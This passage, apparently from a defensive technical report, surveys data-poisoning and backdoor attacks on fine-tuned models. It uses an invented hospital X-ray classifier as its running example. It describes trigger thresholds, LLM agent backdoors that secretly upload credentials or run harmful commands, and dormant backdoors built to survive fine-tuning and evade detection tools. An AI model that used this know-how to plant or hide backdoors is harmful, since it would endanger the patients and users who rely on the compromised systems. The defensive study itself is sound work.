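Increasing the number of poisoned examples from 10 to 25 took the attack from ineffective to fully effective without affecting clean accuracy. Lelle assumes that the attacker trains the adapter, but these runs used an ordinary training procedure on poisoned data, so someone who only contributed data could have caused the same result.

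This is consistent with Liang and colleagues, who found LoRA more resistant than full fine-tuning but not immune. The effect of rank also agrees with their findings. With 25 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 52.8% of the time at rank 8 and 100% of the time at ranks 16 and 32, while average clean accuracy stayed between 95.4% and 96.6%. A hospital that uses LoRA should therefore choose the lowest rank that preserves accuracy, although a few more poisoned examples might have made the attack reliable at rank 8 too.

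Lelle also found signs that the adapter had learned a feature for the trigger. The backdoor responded to 96% of malicious prompts that began with any reference to the same series of standards, but to only 17% with similar references to other series, so it had learned the name of the series rather than the general form of a citation. When Lelle replaced the activity of one group of weight matrices in the middle and later layers, the response to the trigger fell from 0.733 to 0.033, which shows that the backdoor depended on changes well inside the backbone.

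### Why the number of poisoned samples can matter more than their share

Clean scans without the trigger do little to correct the model's response to it, so the formulas for both frozen and updated backbones use the number of poisoned scans, N, rather than their share of the training data.

The way training works adds a second reason. In each step, the model learns from a small batch of b samples, and each sample contributes about 1/b of the change. With learning rate η and E passes through the data, the poisoned samples' total push towards the backdoor is roughly proportional to

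$$\frac{\eta\,E\,N}{b}$$

For a fixed number of passes through the data, adding clean samples does not change how many times the model trains on each poisoned sample. Suppose a hospital has 100 poisoned scans and trains in batches of 32. One pass takes 313 steps with 10,000 scans in total and 3,125 steps with 100,000, but the model trains on each poisoned scan once in both cases. The poisoned share of the dataset does matter if the hospital fixes the number of steps instead. After 313 steps on the larger dataset, the model would have trained on only about 10 of the 100 poisoned scans.

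Many experiments can't separate the effects of the proportion and the number of poisoned samples, because they vary the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size. For example, Zhu and colleagues saw one attack's success rate rise from 42% to 66% as poison went from 10% to 20% of the data, but the number of poisoned samples also doubled.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, varied the number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean data separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. A formula they fitted to the results implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in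 a dataset of 100,000.

They found the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained to switch from English to German after the trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time once 50 to 90 of the examples were poisoned. That is at least 5% of the smallest dataset but less than 0.1% of the largest.

The learning rate mattered much more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The formula above predicts a sixteenfold rise, so it is only a rough guide, but the direction of the change agrees with Zhu and colleagues' results.

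The order of the data also mattered, and poison worked best when spread throughout training. If all of it came first, a long run of clean examples eventually brought the attack success rate close to zero. If it came last, 100 poisoned examples still worked at a constant learning rate, but not when the rate fell towards zero by the end of training. The hospital might therefore gain some protection by training on the outside scans first and its own verified scans last, although it took about 100,000 clean examples to nearly erase the backdoor.

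### A sweep of 161 training runs

Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested a more complicated backdoor in *SilentCall*. They used LoRA to train Qwen3-4B to carry out software tasks by issuing commands. When the date given to the model was in 2026, it issued a second command that uploaded the user's credentials and did not mention this in its reply.

The researchers trained 161 models, each on 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 clean ones. They counted a backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed a backdoor, even when poison made up nearly half of the data. Backdoors became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. When they grouped the runs by share of poison instead, they found no steady trend.

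A run that missed the 90% mark could still be unsafe. In one setting near the boundary, four runs that differed only in their random seed had attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their final training losses were almost identical. A hospital therefore can't assume that a second training run on the same data would be as safe or as compromised as the first.

The share of poisoned examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When at most half the examples were poisoned, 31 of the 36 installed backdoors appeared in at most 2% of requests without the trigger. When more than half were poisoned, only 7 of 27 were that well hidden. The model still learned the command when trained with clean examples, but it also learned from them when not to use it. More clean data can therefore make a backdoor harder to notice.

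### DNA and single-cell models

Two studies tested similar attacks on specialised biological models. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) used rank-16 LoRA to adapt Evo 2 7B, a model that predicts DNA sequences. They trained it on 50,000 stretches of human DNA around variants listed in ClinVar, a public database that clinics consult when they interpret genetic tests.

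The trigger was a 19-letter sequence based on the binding site of CTCF, a protein that helps organise DNA in the cell. In each poisoned stretch, the researchers wrote the letter A 1,000 times after the trigger. They counted an attack as successful only if all 520 letters that the model then generated were A.

| Poisoned stretches (of 50,000) | Success with the trigger | Success on clean DNA |
|---|---|---|
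| about 516 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 860 | 11.8% | 0.0% |
| 1,720 | 76.0% | 0.0% |
| about 3,439 | 91.4% | 0.0% |
| 17,196 | 99.6% | 0.0% |

On clean DNA, the model's output also kept a normal mix of letters. This shows that the backdoor stayed hidden, but Koilakos and colleagues did not measure the adapted model's accuracy on a diagnostic task. A string of As would be easy to spot, so an attacker who wanted to mislead a clinic would need a subtler output, which might take a different amount of poisoned data.

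The backdoor sometimes responded to natural DNA that resembled the trigger. This happened in 5.2% of outputs with about 3,439 poisoned stretches, and in 32.0% with the maximum amount of poison. A patient's own DNA could therefore set off such a backdoor without any action by the attacker.

The same study found a case where clean data prevented a model from learning a trigger, although during pretraining rather than fine-tuning. GENERator, a DNA model that reads six letters at a time, never learned a trigger ending in ATATAT, even when poison reached 2% of its training data. There were about 27,000 poisoned examples, but ATATAT appeared about 31 million times in the data, nearly always followed by ordinary DNA. Triggers with rarer endings worked. The number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data only if clean data rarely contain the trigger. In the hospital's case,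 a scanner mark that appears on thousands of correctly labelled scans of both classes would be a much less effective trigger than a new white square.

In an earlier study, *Unveiling potential threats*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2024) attacked three models that identify cell types from each cell's gene activity. For scGPT and scBERT, they poisoned 5% of the cells by setting low gene readings to zero, slightly changing the others, and giving each cell the attacker's chosen label. GeneFormer uses the ranking of genes instead of their readings, so they designed a separate trigger for it.

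| Model | Clean accuracy, unpoisoned | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| scGPT | 96.8% | 96.2% | 97.6% |
| GeneFormer | 86.2% | 85.7% | 100% |
| scBERT | 96.6% | 96.8% | 100% |

Clean accuracy changed by at most 0.6 points. The trigger for scGPT and scBERT changes much of a cell's profile, which makes it easier to learn than a small local mark. Feng and colleagues found that setting more readings to zero usually made the attack more successful. Laboratories filter out low readings for legitimate reasons, so a contributor's ordinary processing could resemble part of this trigger.

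### Thresholds do not carry over to other tasks

The number of poisoned samples needed for a backdoor varied enormously between these studies.

| Model and backdoor | Poisoned samples | Share of training data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, wrong label (Lelle) | 5 | 0.9% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, wrong label (Lelle) | 25 | 4.4% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, switch to German (Souly and colleagues) | 50 to 90 | 0.05% to 9% | Over 80% |
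| Qwen3-4B, hidden command (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fewer than 750 | Up to 49% | Under 90% in every run |
| Evo 2 7B, repeated letter (Koilakos and colleagues) | 1,720 | 3.4% | 76% |

Part of the difference comes from what the model has to learn. Changing one label is simpler than writing an extra command or producing 520 correct letters in a row. An unusual phrase at the start of a prompt is easier to detect than a change of year. The two Qwen 2.5 models had the same task and trigger, but the larger one needed less poison, so the capacity of the pretrained model matters as well as that of the update.

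Training settings also affect how many poisoned examples are needed. Lelle trained for 200 steps of 16 examples each, which is between five and six passes through the data, so the model was trained on a poisoned example about 140 times. Souly and colleagues used a single pass, so their 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave the model fewer exposures than Lelle's 25.

This matters for small specialised datasets, because users often make up for a lack of data by training for more passes. If 10 of a hospital's 500 scans are poisoned, training for 20 passes shows the model poisoned scans 200 times. Repeating a scan is not equivalent to showing a new one, but relying on a count of poisoned examples from a single-pass experiment could still make the hospital overconfident.

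None of these thresholds comes from a medical image classifier. The hospital's task of choosing between two labels is closest to Lelle's, where 25 poisoned examples were enough. That would be 0.4% of the 6,000 outside scans. The 750 examples in the Qwen3-4B sweep would be 12.5%, which the hospital would have a far better chance of noticing. Planning around 750 would be a mistake, because that figure comes from a backdoor that is harder to learn.

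Adding more of its own verified scans would probably improve the hospital's accuracy, but it would not reliably weaken the poisoning. A lower rank, a lower learning rate or fewer passes over the data could raise the number of poisoned scans an attacker needs. To measure how much accuracy it would give up for that protection, the hospital could plant its own trigger in a copy of its verified data and compare a frozen backbone with several updated versions. It should repeat each run with different random seeds and discard the poisoned copies afterwards.

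## Triggers inherited from the pretrained model

If the hospital was wrong to trust its backbone, freezing the backbone will preserve any backdoor already in it. Updating may overwrite a backdoor the hospital doesn't know about, but backdoors from recent attacks can survive updating.

### Why freezing keeps the trigger

To plant a learned trigger, an attacker needs poisoned scans that make the head respond to whatever shift the trigger causes in the features. An attacker who controls the backbone can choose that shift. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) altered clean backbones so that any image with a white square in the corner received nearly the same features as one reference image from the attacker's chosen class. Other images kept almost the same features as before.

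Suppose the reference image r is an ordinary X-ray of healthy lungs. For any scan x, the backbone g and the head f then give

$$g(T(x)) \approx g(r), \qquad \text{so} \qquad f(g(T(x))) = f(g(r)) = \text{normal}$$

The second part holds if the two sets of features are close enough and the head classifies the reference image correctly. The hospital's clean scans train the head to do that, so the attacker needs no poisoned scans. Since linear probing never changes g, no amount of clean data can move the triggered scan's features away from those of the reference image.

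Jia and colleagues pretrained backbones on two collections of small images, planted triggers in the backbones, and trained classifiers on top of them for other collections. The attacks succeeded 95.0% to 99.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean images usually changed by less than a percentage point. They also planted triggers in copies of two public backbones, OpenAI's CLIP and one from Google, and those attacks succeeded at least 98.9% of the time. The attack also worked when CLIP classified images from the class names alone, a setup with no task-specific training data to check or clean.

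The attacker didn't need the user's data, but the choice of reference image mattered. With one photograph of a truck as the reference, the attack succeeded 99.7% of the time. With two others, it succeeded only 11.6% and 0.2% of the time, because the finished classifier misclassified those photographs. Using all three together raised the rate to 99.2%.

### Why updating can remove it

Updating the backbone allows g to change, but clean scans don't contain the trigger, so nothing in the training data directly penalises the model's response to it. In the two-layer linear model from Kumar and colleagues' theory, full fine-tuning never changes how the features depend on input directions orthogonal to all the training inputs. If the trigger lies in such a direction, its effect on the features stays the same, and only a change in the head can alter its effect on the output.

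Deep networks are more favourable to the user because the same weights process triggered and ordinary images, so weight changes that help with ordinary scans can also disrupt the response to the trigger. The amount of disruption depends on how much the new task changes the weights that the backdoor relies on.

In an early experiment, updating the model appeared to be a complete remedy for inherited triggers. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) introduced the latent backdoor, which targets a class that the pretrained model doesn't have yet. For example, an attacker could prepare a face-recognition model to misidentify anyone wearing a certain pattern as a particular employee. The backdoor starts to work when a company adds that employee to the system.

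Researchers planted a latent backdoor in the 14th layer of a 16-layer face model. It succeeded 100% of the time when the user froze the first 14 or 15 layers. The success rate fell to 0% when fine-tuning updated any layer before the 14th, including when it updated all 16.

However, accuracy fell as the user updated more layers with the same amount of data. The user also wouldn't know which layer held the backdoor, so a hospital that unfreezes only the last block could leave a backdoor in an earlier block untouched. The researchers couldn't plant effective backdoors in the earliest layers, but they thought an attacker with more data and computing power might be able to.

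The attack in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) partly survived fine-tuning. Its trigger still worked 18.2% of the time after the user had fine-tuned the backbone's convolutional layers together with a new head. Clean accuracy rose to 95.24%, which would have given the user no reason to suspect a problem.

The share of the original training data that was poisoned also affects whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor. In *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2023) trained image classifiers on poisoned data and then trained them further on clean images from the same task. When at least 10% of the original data was poisoned, retraining the head or the whole model largely removed the backdoor. When only 0.5% or 1% was poisoned, both methods usually failed. The table shows averages for four attacks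 at those two low rates.

| Further training on clean data | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 89.9% |
| Existing head only | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| Whole model | 92.6% | 74.4% |
| Whole model, with a new head | 93.6% | 52.6% |
| Backbone only, under a new random head that stays fixed | 91.8% | 15.1% |

A backdoor can be harder to remove when less of the training data is poisoned. Min and colleagues found that when 10% of the data was poisoned, the triggered images formed a separate group in the features, so a retrained head could treat them differently from the target class. When only 1% was poisoned, they were mixed in with the target class.

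The last method in the table works because training makes the backbone rearrange its features to fit the random head. It lowers accuracy by about three points, and one attack still succeeded 65% of the time. If a hospital fits a new head and updates the whole model, its approach is closest to the method in the fourth row, where the attack still succeeded about half the time.

### A backdoor that clean fine-tuning activates

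An attacker who expects the user to update every layer can design a backdoor to survive this. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites the latent backdoor's fall from 99% to 0% under full fine-tuning and presents an attack designed to avoid it. When the attacker releases the backbone, the trigger has little or no effect. The backdoor becomes active after the user fine-tunes the whole model on clean data.

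The attacker collects images similar to the user's and simulates the user's likely fine-tuning. The attacker then trains the backbone so that the trigger should work after such fine-tuning, and suppresses the trigger's effect before releasing the backbone. The trigger is a faint pattern that changes each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255.

In one test, the user fine-tuned a ResNet-50 backbone on satellite images from the RESISC collection. The attack success rate rose from 0.01% at release to 87.1% after fine-tuning, with a clean accuracy of 92.9%. Four older attacks reached only 2% to 22% after the same training. Two of them had succeeded more than 97% of the time at release, so full fine-tuning removed most of their effect. The other two had hardly worked at release and improved only slightly.

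The researchers also tested the attack when the data changed. For tumour slides, the user trained on tissue images from three hospitals and tested on images from a fourth, and the attacker's answer was "no tumour". For satellite images, the attacker prepared the backbone with RESISC, the user trained and tested on a different collection, UC Merced, and the attacker's answer was "parking lot".

Jin and colleagues' ordinary attack success rate includes images that already belong to the attacker's class, unlike the definition used earlier. They therefore add a stricter measure, the flip rate, which counts an image only if the trigger changes the model's answer:

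$$\text{flip rate} = \Pr\,[F(x)\neq t \text{ and } F(T(x))=t \mid y\neq t]$$

| Backbone | Test images | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate, all images | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Tumour slides | 88.0% | 91.9% | 71.8% |
| ResNet-50 | Satellite images | 89.0% | 94.1% | 87.5% |
| DINOv2 | Tumour slides | 99.3% | 71.5% | 40.5% |
| DINOv2 | Satellite images | 91.3% | 55.8% | 39.7% |

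The difference between the two measures is largest on the tumour slides. About half of them have no tumour, so a model that ignored the trigger could still score around 50% on the looser measure. The latent backdoor with ResNet-50, for example, scored 57.0% on that measure but had a flip rate of 1.9%.

With DINOv2, the trigger hid about four in ten tumours, a flip rate of 40.5%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 27% to 54%, but even a rate of 27% would be serious in a hospital.

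Full fine-tuning also failed on the tumour slides against two of the older attacks. With ResNet-50, their flip rates were 58.3% and 63.3%, although both rates were below 18% on the UC Merced satellite images. A hospital therefore can't assume a remedy that worked on one kind of image will work on another.

The attacker does need data that resemble the user's. Jin and colleagues prepared a backbone using photographs of house numbers. The flip rate was 45.2% when the user also fine-tuned it on house numbers, but 0.04% on handwritten digits, even though both tasks have the same ten classes. This limit does little to protect the invented hospital, because public collections include chest X-rays with pneumonia.

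The attacker doesn't need much data, however. When the attacker had 3,000 images of house numbers, the ordinary attack success rate was still 55.3% after the user had trained on about 200 times as many. Clean data removed the backdoor in one special case, when the user's training set included every image the attacker had poisoned, without the trigger and with its correct label. A user couldn't arrange this without knowing which images the attacker had used.

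Teaching the backbone the genuine task alongside the backdoor seems to help the trigger work after fine-tuning. In the RESISC experiments, the trigger worked more often when the poisoned backbone had learned the genuine task better. This is probably because the task and the backdoor then depend on the same features, so fine-tuning preserves the backdoor while improving performance on the task. Jin and colleagues' theory doesn't establish how the dormant backdoor becomes active again.

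A related attack may not need data like the user's. In *Dormant Backdoor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) prepared a backbone using only ImageNet, a collection of general photographs, then fine-tuned it with LoRA on five other collections. The attack success rate was below 1% before fine-tuning and above 99% afterwards on all five. But those collections contained everyday subjects such as pets, flowers and food, which also appear in ImageNet, so the result doesn't show that the attack would work on X-rays or tumour slides.

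### Mixed results in speech models

Clean fine-tuning can work very differently on two models with the same kind of backdoor. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Whisper-medium, which transcribes speech, and Qwen2.5-3B, which accepts both speech and text. When one particular person spoke, the model wrote a fixed phrase instead of what the person had said.

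The researchers then fine-tuned the compromised models on different clean recordings. Each cell gives the attack success rates for two target speakers.

| Clean recordings used | Whisper-medium | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% and 66.4% | 41.8% and 50.9% |
| From an unrelated collection | 2.3% and 0.0% | 19.2% and 45.7% |
| From the original collection, without the target speaker | 0.0% and 0.0% | 2.8% and 30.2% |
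| From the original collection, with the target speaker | 0.0% and 0.0% | 0.0% and 0.0% |

Unrelated recordings almost eliminated the backdoor in Whisper-medium but only lowered the average for Qwen2.5-3B from about 46% to 32%. Two speakers are too few to establish why one backdoor in Qwen2.5-3B persisted so much more than the other.

The last row is easier to explain because those recordings paired the trigger, which was the target's voice, with correct transcripts, so the training data directly contradicted the backdoor. A hospital could similarly train on correctly labelled scans that contain a white square, but only if it already suspected that a white square was the trigger.

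### Why LoRA often leaves an inherited trigger in place

LoRA resists new triggers somewhat better than full fine-tuning, but it can be much worse at removing one already in the pretrained model. *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2024) assumes that a third party has poisoned a language model and that the user's own data are clean. Its defence trains a separate module on the user's examples with randomly reassigned labels, rather than repairing the model.

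Training on random labels should make this module's predictions on ordinary inputs low in confidence. If an input contains the inherited trigger, the module may still make a high-confidence prediction, and the system then rejects that input. This filter does not remove the backdoor, so the user needs it for as long as the model is in use.

Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, poisoned three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and LLaMA, and then fine-tuned each on clean data for three tasks. They used two triggers, the meaningless word "mn" and a whole sentence. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and trigger, the attack success rate was between 84% and 100% after LoRA. After full fine-tuning, it was between 9% and 100%, and below 50% in eight of the 18.

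Full fine-tuning did worst on CoLA, where the attacks still succeeded at least 98% of the time. In this task, models judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, and the attacker's chosen answer is "unacceptable". Inserting "mn" makes most sentences unacceptable, so even a clean model might give that answer. Without results from a clean model, it isn't clear how much of the success rate comes from the backdoor.

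Many researchers had blamed LoRA's low rank for its failure to remove backdoors. Luong and Chen argue that the size and direction of the correction matter more. For a single layer, the model computes with W + sBA, where W is the poisoned table of weights, BA is LoRA's correction and s is a scaling factor. In simplified form, the correction overrides the trigger when

$$s > \frac{\rho_{bd}}{\rho_{cl}-\rho_{tr}} \cdot \frac{\sigma_{W}}{\sigma_{BA}}$$

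σ_W and σ_BA are the largest factors by which W and BA can stretch an input. ρ_bd measures how strongly the poisoned weights push a triggered input towards the attacker's answer. ρ_cl measures how strongly the correction supports the right answer on clean inputs, and ρ_tr how much the trigger can weaken that support. The condition only makes sense if ρ_cl is larger than ρ_tr.

Suppose ρ_bd is 0.3, ρ_cl is 0.5 and ρ_tr is 0.2, and the poisoned weights can stretch an input 20 times as much as the correction can. The scaling factor must then exceed 20, but users often set it to about 1 or 2. Luong and Chen found that real LoRA corrections were far weaker than the pretrained weights because the models could already do much of the task.

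Increasing s after training eventually suppressed the trigger, but very large values also reduced clean accuracy. Luong and Chen therefore propose a modified method that encourages the correction to learn more of the task and to avoid the main directions of the pretrained weights. The method then scales the correction up to match those weights. For BERT on film reviews with the "mn" trigger, this lowered the attack success rate from 99.7% to 7.5%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 92%. But with the sentence trigger on CoLA, the attack success rate was still 60% for BERT and 75% for RoBERTa.

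Results for image models are more mixed. Li and colleagues also tested an ordinary patch backdoor that wasn't designed to survive fine-tuning. When the attacker hadn't seen the user's images, LoRA cut the backdoor's success rate from over 90% to between 4% and 64%. LoRA can therefore remove some inherited triggers, but a hospital shouldn't choose it for that purpose.

### What file checks can and can't establish

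A digital signature has the same limits as the checksums described earlier. Both can show that a third party has altered a backbone, but not that the provider planted a trigger or unknowingly trained on poisoned data.

A backdoor from poisoned pretraining data can survive several stages of clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, pretrained language models on text that was 0.1% poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command in response to a file path containing a certain company name.

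The largest model produced the harmful command in at least one of 32 attempts for 92.7% of triggered requests. This figure isn't comparable with the image results, because succeeding at least once in 32 attempts is much easier than succeeding on a single attempt. The rate was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of symbols.

The backdoor hardly worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It started working when the first stage of clean training taught the model that format. A backdoor can therefore seem dormant at release even if nobody deliberately hid it, which is a reason to test a model again after fine-tuning.

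Ordinary performance tests did not reveal the poisoning either. After pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on a set of general tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. Signature checks could also have missed the poisoning, because every file in this experiment could have been validly signed.

A record of the model's origins can reduce the remaining doubt if it lists the sources of the pretraining data, when the provider collected them, who could alter them, and which earlier models the provider started from. The hospital could then choose a backbone trained on a fixed, documented collection over one trained on text or images that anyone could have posted online. It would still have to trust the provider to be honest, and even a complete list of sources doesn't show that each one was clean.

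### Detection tools and their failures

Several tools are meant to find or remove a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. Jin and colleagues tested seven of them against their dormant backdoor, mostly with ResNet-50 and satellite images. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 87% of the time after fine-tuning.

| Tool | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Searches for a small pattern that moves images into one class | Flagged none of 5 models before fine-tuning and 1 of 5 after, but named the wrong classes |
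| DECREE | Searches for a compact pattern that gives all images similar features | Flagged none, before or after |
| DeDe | Rejects images that it can't reconstruct well from their features | Rejected 79% to 89% of clean images |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes parts of the network that clean images rarely activate | Attack still succeeded 60% of the time after pruning and then fine-tuning |
| MIMIC | Retrains the backbone to imitate a reference model | Success fell below 4%, then rose to between 7% and 47% after more clean fine-tuning |
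| MARTINI | Reconstructs a likely trigger and trains the model to ignore it | Attack succeeded 82% of the time after more clean fine-tuning |
| CLIP-Inspector | Reconstructs a trigger for CLIP models and uses it to repair them | Flagged all 5 models and cut success to 2%, with 95% clean accuracy |

Neural Cleanse and DECREE look for backdoors by searching for an unusually small trigger pattern. Jin and colleagues' trigger is faint and covers the whole image, which may explain why both tools missed it. Neural Cleanse also failed to detect the backdoored classifiers in Jia and colleagues' earlier experiments, and it can't check a pretrained model for a latent backdoor because the model doesn't have the target class yet.

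The results for MIMIC and MARTINI show that a low attack success rate immediately after a repair can be misleading. If the hospital fine-tunes a repaired backbone, it needs to test the finished model too. CLIP-Inspector clearly succeeded, but it works only on CLIP models. All five models in its test had backdoors, so the result doesn't measure how often the tool would flag a clean model.

A scan that finds nothing may therefore reduce the risk very little. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 2% chance that its backbone has a backdoor, and its tool detects one backdoor in five and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance is still

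$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.8}{0.02 \times 0.8 + 0.98} \approx 1.6\%$$

A scan is still worth running if it is cheap, because it may catch a simple patch that a careless attacker left visible.

### Comparison with an independent model

The hospital can also build a second model on an unrelated backbone and compare the two models' answers on each new scan. A trigger built into one backbone shouldn't affect the other, so the two answers should often differ on a triggered scan. The hospital doesn't need to guess what the trigger looks like, and the check also applies to a backdoor that becomes active only after fine-tuning.

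In the first invented example, the clean model classified 12.5% of pneumonia scans with a white square as normal. If the second model behaved the same way, it would still detect pneumonia in the other 87.5%. A radiologist could review the scans that the two models classified differently.

The drawback is that most disagreements would come from ordinary mistakes. If each model is 91% accurate and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on about 16% of scans. In practice, both models tend to make mistakes on the same scans, so there would be fewer disagreements to review, but comparing the models would also be less likely to reveal the first one's mistakes.

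The comparison works only if the backbones are independent. If both providers trained on the same public images, or one started from the other's model, a single poisoned source could give both backbones the same trigger. The hospital should also train both models only on scans it has verified, because the clinics' poisoned scans could teach both models to make the same mistake.

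## Finding and suppressing poisoned samples during fine-tuning

A hospital that trains only on scans it has verified avoids the poisoned scans from the clinics, but loses whatever genuine variety the clinics' 6,000 scans contain. To use those scans safely, it has to find the poisoned ones before training or stop the model from learning from them. How well each method works depends on which layers the hospital trains, and both can discard rare but genuine cases along with the poisoned ones.

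### Outliers in feature space

Many detectors train a model on the suspect data, compute each sample's features and flag samples whose features differ markedly from those of others with the same label. Activation clustering divides each class into two groups and flags the smaller one as suspect. Another common method, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), is spectral signatures. It finds the direction in which a class's features vary most and flags the samples that lie furthest along it.

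A short calculation shows when this should work. Suppose poisoned samples make up a share ε of a class, and their features lie a distance δ from those of the genuine samples. They add ε(1 − ε)δ² to the variance in that direction. If σ is the largest natural spread of the class in any direction, the poison becomes the main source of variation when roughly

$$\delta > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}$$

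If 20% of the class is poisoned, δ must exceed 2.5σ. In the hospital's case, 100 poisoned scans among about 6,100 scans labelled "normal" would have to lie nearly 8σ away.

The formula doesn't distinguish poison from a small group of genuine scans. If 100 of the "normal" scans came from patients with an unusual but harmless chest shape, and the backbone gave them distinctive features, the detector would flag them for the same reason.

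The distance δ depends on which parts of the model the hospital trains. Full fine-tuning can create a feature for the trigger, which moves the poisoned scans away from the rest of their class. With a frozen backbone, a pneumonia scan with a white square keeps nearly the same features as any other pneumonia scan, so it looks like an accidental labelling mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 plots, poisoned and clean images formed clearly separate groups when they trained the whole network, but the boundary blurred or disappeared when they trained only the head.

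They then ran six detectors on the head-only model, removed the flagged images and retrained the head. Two of the detectors, ASSET and confusion training, could also use 1,000 clean images.

| Detector | Patch: poison found | Patch: clean images flagged | Patch: attack success afterwards | Blended: poison found | Blended: attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.2% | – | 89.1% |
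| STRIP | 6.1% | 6.2% | 87.2% | 6.0% | 83.0% |
| Activation clustering | 71.9% | 5.6% | 76.0% | 0.0% | 82.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 49.8% | 37.2% | 59.2% | 64.5% | 39.2% |
| SPECTRE | 22.2% | 37.9% | 74.8% | 29.4% | 68.6% |
| ASSET | 32.2% | 1.2% | 64.7% | 22.9% | 87.1% |
| Confusion training | 0.0% | – | 92.2% | 0.0% | 89.1% |

Activation clustering worked best against the patch, where it removed about 900 of the 1,250 poisoned images, along with about 2,700 clean ones. The remaining 350 poisoned images were still enough for the attack to succeed 76% of the time. It found none of the images with the blended pattern. Spectral signatures lowered the attack success rate further but discarded more than a third of the clean images, and accuracy on the patch dataset fell from 85.0% to 78.3%.

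Freezing the backbone makes a trigger harder to learn but also makes the poisoned samples harder to find. To find them, a hospital with enough computing power could fully fine-tune a temporary copy of the model, search that copy's features for outliers, and then train the final head on the original frozen backbone. This should work best against simple triggers and large amounts of poisoned data. Some attacks keep poisoned features mixed with clean ones even in a fully trained network, and Min and colleagues saw the same mixing when only 1% of the data was poisoned.

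### Suppressing whatever the model learns first

A network trained from scratch usually learns a backdoor trigger before the genuine task. Anti-backdoor learning therefore isolates the samples whose training error falls fastest and trains the model to unlearn them.

With a frozen backbone, the fastest-learned samples are mostly clean, probably because the pretrained features make the genuine task easy from the start. Zhang and colleagues found that a head learned a patch about as fast as clean traffic signs, and a blended pattern more slowly than either. When they isolated the 1% of images learned fastest in the patch dataset, all 392 were clean. Unlearning them cut accuracy from 77.5% to 46.7%, and the attack still succeeded 64.9% of the time. Isolating the fastest 20% caught 146 of the 562 poisoned images, but accuracy fell to 14.3%.

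A related method first trains a model briefly, so it learns mainly the easy patterns, and then trains a second model to share as little information with it as possible. At its strongest setting, this method cut accuracy from 79.2% to 61.5%, and the patch still worked 77.5% of the time. These methods don't single out rare cases, and they harm performance on ordinary ones when the backbone is frozen.

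### Trusted Core Bootstrapping

Because poisoned samples were so hard to identify, Zhang and colleagues searched for clean ones instead. A defender needs to find only enough clean samples to start from. The researchers' method, Trusted Core Bootstrapping, has four stages.

1. **Select seeds.** Train a head on all the data, then group each class's samples by their features at several layers. Keep the samples that belong to the largest group at every layer, and rank them by how many of their nearest neighbours stay the same from layer to layer. The top 1% of each class become the seeds.
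2. **Expand the clean set.** Train the head on the remaining data while also training it on the seeds with random wrong labels. This disrupts what it knows about the genuine task but not about the trigger, so the samples it now gets most wrong are almost all clean. Add those to the seeds and repeat.
3. **Filter the backbone's channels.** A channel is a part of a layer that computes one kind of feature. Adjust the backbone's normalisation settings until the model does badly on the whole dataset, then learn a weight between 0 and 1 for each channel that restores accuracy on the clean set. Keep the roughly 90% of channels that help most and reset the others.
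4. **Retrain.** Train the head and the reset channels on the clean set, adding the samples that the model finds easiest. Later, train a temporary copy on the leftover samples and add those it is slowest to learn, since difficult clean samples usually take longer to learn than poisoned ones. Stop when the clean set holds 90% of the data.

The first two stages were accurate. In 212 of 225 tests, none of the seeds was poisoned. When the clean set had grown to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, it contained at most seven poisoned images under any of the seven attacks.

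The next table gives the final results with a clean backbone on ImageNet-10, a set of about 10,000 photographs in ten classes. The last two attacks are designed to keep poisoned features mixed with clean ones.

| Attack | Accuracy, undefended | Attack success, undefended | Accuracy, defended | Attack success, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 85.1% | 92.9% | 80.5% | 3.9% |
| Blended pattern | 85.0% | 40.4% | 81.7% | 2.4% |
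| Faint pattern, correct labels | 86.3% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 2.9% |
| TaCT | 85.9% | 95.0% | 84.5% | 3.3% |
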